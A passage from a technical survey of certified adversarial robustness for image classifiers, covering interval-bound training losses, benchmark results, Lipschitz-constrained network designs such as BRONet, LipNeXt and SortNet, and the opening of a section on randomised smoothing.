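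*BernBRS* (2026), which trains networks with polynomial units, adjusts ε according to certified accuracy instead of using a fixed ramp. It starts ε at a tenth of the target. After each epoch it multiplies ε by 1.25 if certified accuracy on 2,000 images is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. Eleven consecutive increases are enough to reach the target. But the 80% threshold suits only easy tasks. No published network comes near that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the rule would hold ε below that target indefinitely. The 2,000 images also come from the test set, which compromises any later score on it.

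Verification, the last step, can take longer than all the others. On part of one A100 GPU, Melis and colleagues needed about seven hours to train their 2/255 network and three days to verify it. At 8/255, they needed four hours to train and ten hours to verify. A plausible reason verification was faster is that training at the larger radius relies far more on IBP, and so produces a network that fast methods can verify.

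### The losses, and which of them are bounds

Five losses cover most of the field. In the table, m_IBP is the IBP bound on the lead over the whole ball and m_attack is the lead at the point an attack finds. The last two columns show each loss applied to the example above.

| Method | Loss | Value in the example | Upper bound on the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | L(m_IBP) | 0.80 | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | L(β·m_CROWN + (1 − β)·m_IBP) | 0.51 at β = 1 | Yes |
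| SABR | L(m_small), the IBP bound over a smaller box | 0.48 | No |
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α)·L(m_attack) + α·L(m_IBP) | 0.44 at α = 0.01 | No |
| AD-CERT | (1 − α)·KL(teacher, student) + α·L(m_IBP) | 0.015 at α = 0.01 | No |

CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds, which take little compute, for the inner layers and a CROWN bound for the output. During the ramp, β falls from 1 to 0, so training ends on plain IBP. Any weighted average of two valid bounds on the lead is also valid, so the loss remains an upper bound throughout.

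SABR first runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack reaches. The box has radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the original ball. In the example τ is 0.1, so the box around (0.8, 0.2) has radius 0.03. IBP shows that the lead is at least 0.48 in this box, but the lead falls to 0.4 elsewhere in the ball. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU, which moves the loss further from a true bound.

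MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the attack loss and the IBP loss. This sum can be above or below the true worst-case loss. In the example, α = 0.5 gives 0.62, above the true value of 0.51. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the two leads before applying L. De Palma calls losses of this type "expressive" because adjusting one parameter moves them continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP.

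AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with a term that trains the student to imitate the teacher. The teacher assigns probabilities p to the labels of the clean image, and the student assigns probabilities q at the attacked point. The term is their KL divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the two match but is not a bound of any kind. In the example, the teacher is 70% sure of "positive" and the student gives 65% at the attacked point, so the divergence is under 0.01 even though the true worst-case loss is 0.51.

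Imitation has an advantage over the attack loss, which keeps falling as the lead grows, so minimizing it always means increasing the lead. The divergence used for imitation is smallest at a finite lead, which for this teacher is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gentler target makes training smoother.

However, the student has to be trained on attacked images. In a test without the IBP term, a student that matched the teacher only on clean images withstood attacks on 30.72% of images at 2/255. One that matched it on attacked images reached 73.62%, slightly better than the teacher. A robust teacher raises certified accuracy only slightly. At 8/255, AD-CERT reached 35.85% with the robust teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one.

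None of this affects the validity of the final certificate, because the loss only determines the trained weights, and a sound verifier then checks those weights over the whole ball. A poor loss lowers certified accuracy by producing a network that fails verification, but it cannot create a false proof. However, the developer can no longer treat the training loss as a guarantee. Melis and colleagues could not use theirs to choose the best epoch, so they averaged the weights from several stages of training.

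### Why looser bounds often train better

For years researchers found that training with IBP produced better networks than training with CROWN, even though CROWN usually proves far more about a given network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several relaxations by using each to train the same convolutional network on MNIST, at a radius of 0.3. IBP, the loosest, certified 86.8% of test images, while CROWN certified 70.2%. hBox, whose bounds are provably never worse than IBP's on any network, reached only 83.7%.

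The problem must be in the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would always do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, because hBox can certify every input that IBP can on any network IBP training finds. Gradient descent is imperfect, and they identify two features of the tighter bounds that hinder it.

The first problem is that CROWN's bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a single unit, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight and x runs from −1 to 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives exactly that. CROWN bounds the unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, usually the one that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. Up to w = 0 it picks the flat line, and the bound is 1. Just above w = 0 it switches to the sloping line, and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on either side doesn't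 reflect this jump, so training can cross it and then follow a slope that leads to a poor solution. A large network has such jumps at many of its units.

The second feature is sensitivity. IBP bounds change piecewise linearly as the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction. CROWN bounds divide one interval limit by another at every unstable unit, so they become ratios of polynomials whose degree grows multiplicatively with depth. For a network with three affine layers of 100 units each, the paper's formula gives a maximum degree of 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. This would explain why DeepZ, a tight relaxation with no jumps, also did badly (69.8%).

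If the optimiser is the problem, a smoother loss should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over random perturbations of the weights. On a small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy with ordinary gradients was 37.69% for IBP and 36.72% for CROWN. With smoothing, CROWN rose to 38.95% and IBP fell to 34.09%.

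At 8/255, CROWN again beat IBP when both were smoothed, but only because smoothing made IBP much worse. Smoothed CROWN reached 22.19%, well below the 25.72% that IBP reached with ordinary gradients. The smoothed runs were short and lightly tuned, which may partly explain these results.

The puzzle also seems narrower than its name suggests. Loose bounds appear to have a real advantage at large radii, but at small ones it depends on the network and the tuning. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main experiments at large radii only. On a somewhat deeper network at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues report 53.16% for CROWN and 45.36% for IBP without smoothing. In the tuned comparison by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP beats IBP at 2/255 (57.11% to 55.99%) and loses at 8/255 (32.59% to 35.28%).

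Something other than smoothness must therefore favour IBP at large radii, and propagation tightness is a good candidate. Propagation tightness is the width of the exact output range divided by the width that IBP computes, treating the network as linear near the input. The ratio is 0.5 for the two-unit network at (1, 0), because x₂ cancels in the real score but not in the IBP bound. It would be 1 if every path from an input to the score had the same sign.

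IBP training pushes the weights towards that state, so the bound becomes accurate for the trained network. However, the network can no longer make much use of cancellation, and hence of differences between neighbouring pixels. Mao and colleagues find a much higher propagation tightness in networks trained for large radii. At small radii, the best networks have a tightness close to zero, so a strong verifier has to compute tighter bounds after training.

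IBP also remains in use because it takes less computation. The seven-layer network that most papers train on CIFAR-10 has about 17 million parameters, and Balauca and colleagues found full CROWN training too computationally demanding at that size.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that some of IBP's weakness would remain even with perfect training. They place points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and ask for a certified radius α around each. For any α below 1, the balls don't touch, and a network with one hidden layer can classify all of them robustly. But IBP cannot prove this robustness for any one-hidden-layer network once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points when α = 0.5.

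Their main theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and uses only three points. Suppose the correct label is constant on each of the intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3] and changes at −1 and 1. Then there is no such network for which IBP can prove the correct label on every ball strictly inside one of these intervals.

Mirman and colleagues present the three-point result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. This goes further than the theorem, because the regions in the theorem touch, whereas a certificate at 2/255 leaves a gap between classes unless two images with different labels lie within 4/255 of each other. An earlier theorem, which Jovanović and colleagues cite, shows that networks that IBP can analyse can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The three-point result therefore does not set an upper limit on certified accuracy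 for CIFAR-10, though the network required might be enormous.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. All the networks use the seven-layer design. The first five rows come from Mao and colleagues, who retrained the older methods with equal care. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, extends CC-IBP by also training the network to imitate a teacher's internal features. Its figures are averages over six runs.

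| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
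| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The newer losses are clearly better at the two small radii. At 2/255, AD-CERT beats IBP by 9 points of certified accuracy and nearly 12 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, years of work have improved on plain IBP by only about half a point of certified accuracy and five points of clean accuracy. SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

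Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90. The verifiers and time limits also differ between papers. Much of the apparent progress has come from comparisons with weak baselines. On MNIST at 0.3, the newest methods were reported to cut certified error by 8% relative to IBP, but the reduction shrank to 2.5% when Mao and colleagues tuned both IBP and the newer methods.

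The same problem affects the comparison between the two distillation methods. Melis and colleagues ran both with the same teacher, code base and verifier, and at 2/255 AD-CERT scored 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. But CC-Dist had to use settings chosen for AD-CERT. De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist average 64.43%, so most of the gap probably reflects tuning.

Konstantin Kaulen's network from the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04% at 2/255, beating AD-CERT's previous best of 65.08%. Kaulen and colleagues argue for comparing methods across their whole range of clean and certified accuracy, since a single setting can favor either one. Progress has been slow. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 record as 60.5% and already called the field stagnant.

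### How the cost in clean accuracy grows

A certified network loses clean accuracy both because it has to be robust and because a verifier has to be able to prove that it is. Adversarial training lowers accuracy only for the first reason, so it can help separate the two effects. The middle column below shows the stronger of the two adversarial methods that Mao and colleagues tested.

| Task and radius | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | AD-CERT |
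|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.58% | 99.25% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.51% | 98.85% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% | 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% | 53.69% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, making a network robust to attacks lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and making that robustness provable lowers it by another 10. At 8/255, the drops are about 12 and 25 points. This split is rough because the adversarially trained networks also withstand more attacks than the certified ones do. On MNIST, both drops are below one point even at a radius of 0.3, so ε alone is a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy, which depends on how much of the task's useful detail is smaller than the perturbation.

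Proving a radius constrains the network more as ε grows, because interval widths grow with ε. At 8/255 the intervals entering the first layer are four times as wide as at 2/255, and training has to keep them from overwhelming the correct class's lead. AD-CERT's settings accordingly give the IBP term a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so the bound restricts the network much more at the larger radius. Mao and colleagues also find that certified training on CIFAR-10 fails to keep enough units active when ε is large.

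Reducing the weight of the IBP term recovers clean accuracy, but reducing it too far lowers certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and resistance to attacks both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply once the verifier could no longer complete its proofs.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from requiring the same radius for every input. Mao and colleagues tested six networks, each trained with a different certified method on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and found 452 of 10,000 test digits that none of the six could certify. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero. Some inputs are harder to certify than others, and training with a uniform ε sacrifices accuracy in an attempt to certify them.

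Nurlanov and colleagues instead give each training image its own radius. They increase ε until the IBP bound on the lead reaches zero, which takes two to four root-finding steps, and compute the verified loss at that radius. In the two-unit example, the radius is 0.25. On CIFAR-10, at a clean accuracy of 75%, their networks had an average certified radius of 18% of the maximum, against 9% for ordinary IBP training. They measured every radius with IBP alone, which disadvantages methods such as SABR that rely on a stronger verifier after training. An average radius is also of limited use to someone who needs a guarantee at a particular ε, because large radii on easy images can offset very small ones on the rest.

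## Networks built with a known limit on their sensitivity

A verifier calculates how far a network's scores can move when the input changes. This calculation is unnecessary if the network's design already limits how fast the scores can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Anyone who knows L can calculate a certified radius from a single ordinary prediction.

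### From margin to radius

Let M be the margin, and suppose the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. The label then stays the same within

radius = M / (L√2).

A change δ to the input moves the scores by a vector v of length at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of the top label y over a rival j changes by v_y − v_j. For a given length of v, the lead falls most when the top score drops and the rival's score rises by the same amount while the other scores don't change, so v_y − v_j ≥ −√2‖v‖₂. The lead therefore remains at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖₂, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below M/(L√2).

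With a margin of 0.9 and L = 1, the radius is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by 0.45 and raise the runner-up by 0.45. This changes the scores by a distance of √(0.45² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.64, and with L = 1 the input has to move at least as far. In the ℓ∞ norm both scores can move by the full amount at once, so the divisor is 2L and the radius would be 0.45. For a classifier with a single signed score, the radius is |score|/L, without the extra factor. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has L = 5 and a score of 8, so this formula gives its exact radius, 1.6.

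The bound is usually pessimistic. Massena and colleagues note that the argument allows the scores to move in any direction, including some that no permitted change to the input can produce.

### Why an ordinary network's constant is no use

Every network of affine and ReLU layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. In the ℓ2 norm, an affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. If 20 affine layers each have a constant of 3, the bound is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of two billionths.

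The product is loose because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. But even the exact constant would be disappointingly large, because ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no sound method could certify a larger radius there. A network with L = 1 had a much smaller margin on the same image but a certified radius of 0.24.

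For the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the product is exact because the first layer stretches all directions equally. That layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The second layer adds the two units and stretches by at most √2, so the product is 2. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1, and the certified ℓ2 radius of 1/2 equals the true one. A square matrix Q that leaves every vector's length unchanged is called orthogonal, and satisfies QᵀQ = I. Most certifiable designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

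### Keeping every layer at 1

The simplest approach adds a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W, equal to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. This penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on it changes a stretch of σ to σ(1 + (1 − σ²)/2), so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. The classification loss also changes the weights, so they end up close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal, and the certificate has to use the measured constants of the trained layers.

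Reparameterisation removes this gap. The network stores a matrix θ of unrestricted numbers and computes its weights from θ with a formula that always gives a valid layer. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

A = θ − θᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The layer multiplies its input by Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ. Since Aᵀ = −A, the inverse of I + A always exists, and QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. This product equals I because I + A and I − A commute. For example, if θ has rows (3, 0.2) and (0.7, −1), then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This Q sends (1, 2) to (2.2, 0.4), and both vectors have length √5. Gradient descent can therefore change θ freely while the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

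Image networks use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Instead, a Fourier transform can turn the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the formula can then be applied to each one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use this method with a formula that needs less computation, W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. It reverses vectors in the span of V and leaves vectors orthogonal to that span unchanged. V can be narrow, which saves memory, and the formula needs no iterative approximation. Their layer is called BRO and their network BRONet.

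The remaining approach changes the optimiser instead of the network. An ordinary gradient step would leave an orthogonal matrix W no longer orthogonal, so the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. It then moves along the set by multiplying W by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, because this exponential is always orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes this practical for large networks by computing only the first few terms of the exponential's series, I + A + A²/2 + …, which is accurate enough because the steps are so small. Once per epoch, it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

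This kind of optimiser works on matrices, and nobody has a version for convolution kernels. LipNeXt instead moves some channels of the image one position up, down, left or right and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign, and does nothing else. The theorem applies only when the kernel is small compared with the image. For example, on a row of three pixels that wraps around, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves distances without being a shift. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

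A slightly wrong Lipschitz constant L invalidates every certificate. The power method, the usual way to measure a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and inflates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that exposed exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. They also point out that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A buyer should ask for upper bounds on the constants, computed from the final weights.

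### Training for margin

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero. Its certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs on which the correct label leads by a margin of more than L√2·ε, so training has to raise the margins above that threshold. With L = 1, the threshold is 0.20 for ε = 36/255 and 0.60 for ε = 108/255.

The common loss subtracts an offset m from the correct label's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and applies cross-entropy. With two labels this is

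loss = t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)),

where M is now the lead of the correct label. The slope of this loss determines how hard each image pulls on the weights, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Offset m | Temperature t | Pull at M = −0.1 | Pull at M = 0.4 | Pull at M = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

With the small offset, training concentrates on misclassified images and almost ignores an image that is already correctly classified with a margin of 0.4. With the larger offset, that image influences training about as much as a misclassified one. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the radii of two images with different labels add up to at most the distance between them. Enlarging some margins therefore lowers clean accuracy elsewhere. A higher temperature gives more influence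 to images that have already passed the target, which according to Brau and colleagues raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy further.

Temperature also makes fixing L at 1 less restrictive. Dividing the scores by t changes the network's constant from 1 to 1/t, as *LiST* (2026) makes explicit. The margin scales by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same, but the loss changes.

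Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network's capacity is too limited for it to reach a large margin on every image, so training for one is futile. Their "logit annealing" loss multiplies each image's term by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so an image contributes little once its margin is large. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with plain cross-entropy to 0.284 with logit annealing.

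### Results in the ℓ2 norm

These are the strongest recent results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, along with those of AOL, an older network tuned for large radii. Some networks were also trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
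| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra data helps these networks more than extra parameters. Without extra data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at the two larger radii. The benefit of generated images levels off, though. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), one network's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 64.39% with no generated images to 68.93% with 1 million and 69.03% with 10 million.

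ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
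| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt gains 3 points over earlier work at a radius of 36/255. It beats BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, with about 23 times as many parameters, although LipNeXt might improve with such images too. Training the 2-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points.

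These percentages aren't comparable with those for ℓ∞ radii. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.65 of a brightness step. A radius of 1, spread over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, allows only about 0.66 of a step each. But a certificate at either radius also covers larger changes confined to a few pixels.

### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

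For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best results come from SortNet, an unusual Lipschitz design. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy for it. These are about 4.5 points and one point higher, respectively, than the results for AD-CERT, the strongest interval-trained network at that radius in the previous section's table. Altstidl and colleagues raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78% with generated images. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about 8 points below AD-CERT's.

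Standard Lipschitz networks perform poorly in the ℓ∞ norm. An affine layer has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1 only if the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most 1, which makes it hard to compute a logical AND with a large certified radius. Suppose d inputs are each 0 or 1, and the label is positive only if all are 1. The score min(x) − 1/2 has constant 1 and certifies a radius of 1/2 on every input. Zhang and colleagues prove that no standard Lipschitz network, however deep, can certify a radius greater than 1/(2d) on every input.

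This follows from averaging over the d ways to switch a single input from 1 to 0, starting with all inputs at 1. Each input changes by 1/d on average. A unit whose absolute weights sum to at most 1 cannot have a larger average change than the units that feed it, and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase that change. Each final score therefore changes by at most 1/d on average. For at least one switch, the difference between the two labels' scores changes by at most 2/d, yet it has to change sign. The margin before or after that switch must then be at most 1/d, so the radius there is at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.04 of a brightness step.

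Taking a maximum, a minimum or any other ranked value avoids the problem, because these operations have an ℓ∞ constant of 1 without averaging. Each SortNet unit adds its own constants to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. For the values 5, 3 and 1 with ρ = 0.3, the unit outputs 3.5 + 0.63 + 0.063, or about 4.19. Sorting is slow, so during training each unit instead drops each input with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest, which gives the same result on average.

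SortNet certifies the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 8 seconds, while Melis and colleagues needed ten hours to verify their 8/255 network. Training SortNet takes 14 seconds per epoch, but Altstidl and colleagues ran at least 3,000 epochs. The network consists largely of fully connected layers, whose computational requirements grow with the square of their width. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, its certified accuracy at 1/255 is 9.54%.

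### What a 1-Lipschitz classifier can represent

Limiting L to 1 does not by itself rule out any decision boundary that a Lipschitz network can draw, since dividing all the scores by the same number lowers L without changing any label. The limit does restrict the margin, and therefore how close together inputs with different labels can be when both need a large radius. A later section covers target functions that change faster than the limit allows.

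Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the ℓ2 norm. They constructed a function that certifies half that distance, about 16 times 36/255. This shows that the classes are far enough apart to allow certified radii this large. But the function essentially memorises the data and would probably do badly on new images, so it doesn't show that anyone can learn a classifier that achieves such radii on new images.

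*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) gives two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant L of a network that fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level. With p parameters of moderate size, L must be at least of order √(n/p), so a small network that fits the noise must be sensitive to its input. With d input values, L must also be at least of order n^(1/d), whatever the size of the network. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the second bound has little effect. For a million examples of five sensor readings each, it is about 16, before constant factors. Neither bound applies to a network that does not fit the noise.

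A network's building blocks can also weaken its certificate. The function |x| never changes faster than x does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. ReLU units express it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which the product of the layers' constants is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no stack of affine and ReLU layers has a smaller product in the ℓ∞ norm, so the certified radius would be half what the true constant allows. Units that take absolute values or sort their inputs in pairs avoid this problem, and adding each layer's input back to its output also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with such shortcuts can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They know of no equivalent result for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

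Sorting, absolute values and ReLU are all piecewise linear. Leino (2023) shows in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this weakens the margin certificate in the ℓ2 norm. For any boundary, the distance to it is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives exact certificates. But the points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc, and the contours of a piecewise linear score are made of straight segments, so the score cannot match the distance exactly near the corner.

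Suppose the label is "negative" where every coordinate is positive, and "positive" elsewhere. A natural piecewise linear score for "positive" is the largest of −x₁, …, −x_d, which has Lipschitz constant 1. At the point (−1, …, −1) it certifies a radius of 1, but the corner at the origin is √d away. With 100 coordinates, the certified radius is a tenth of the true one. In ten dimensions, Leino's formula implies that over 99% of the points in a cube of width ε opposite such a corner are robust at radius ε, but the certificate covers none of them. A network can approximate the curved surface of points at a fixed distance from the corner with many short linear pieces, but this uses up capacity, so Leino suggests smooth activations instead. The latest networks, BRONet and LipNeXt, are already partly curved because they pool each channel by taking its ℓ2 norm.

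### Why attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, rely on attention. Each position in the input, called a token, receives a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from products between pairs of tokens, passed through softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. Multiplying tokens by each other makes attention's sensitivity hard to limit. Softmax does not add to this difficulty, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output never changes by more than half the change in its input, in any ℓp norm.

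If three tokens have the values t, s and −s, and all the layer's weights are 1, the first token's output is the average of t, s and −s, weighted in proportion to e^(t²), e^(ts) and e^(−ts). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is zero. Its rate of change with t is then (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100, so no finite L bounds this rate for every s. If the size of the inputs has a known limit, a finite L exists, but it grows with the square of that limit.

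Researchers have tried replacing the dot product in attention with a squared distance between tokens, whose Lipschitz constant grows with sequence length, or with a scaled measure of the angle between them. Standard layer normalisation must also be replaced, because it amplifies changes without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. These replacements have mostly been used to stabilise training, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids the problem by using fixed shifts instead of attention to mix information between positions.

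## Certifying a radius by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, whereas verifiers and Lipschitz designs depend on knowing what the network computes internally. If a large enough majority of the predictions agree, a small change to the input cannot change the majority prediction, whatever the classifier is. The method therefore also works for transformers and other networks with no useful Lipschitz constant.

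### From votes to a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. In this procedure, a network called the base classifier labels each noisy copy of the input.

1. Choose a noise level σ. Each noisy copy adds to every input value an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
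2. Run the base classifier on a few copies, typically 100, and note the most common label, A.
3. Run it on n new copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for A.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets label A. The chance that p exceeds the true probability is at most α, usually 0.001.
5. If p is above 1/2, return A with a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

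Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. Step 3 requires new copies because reusing the ones used to choose A as the winner would overstate A's support.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and A gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. With α = 0.001, the lower limit on A's probability is about 0.989, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 1.145. If the true probability were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2% here.

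Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies get label A, the lower limit is α^(1/n), the probability at which n votes in a row for A would have a chance of only α. This sets a ceiling on the radius:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
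| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.91, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, so in practice a larger radius requires a larger σ.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

When an attacker moves the input x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the region where the base classifier answers A stays fixed. To prove a radius, we must find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that this region could contain, given that it contains a share p of the original.

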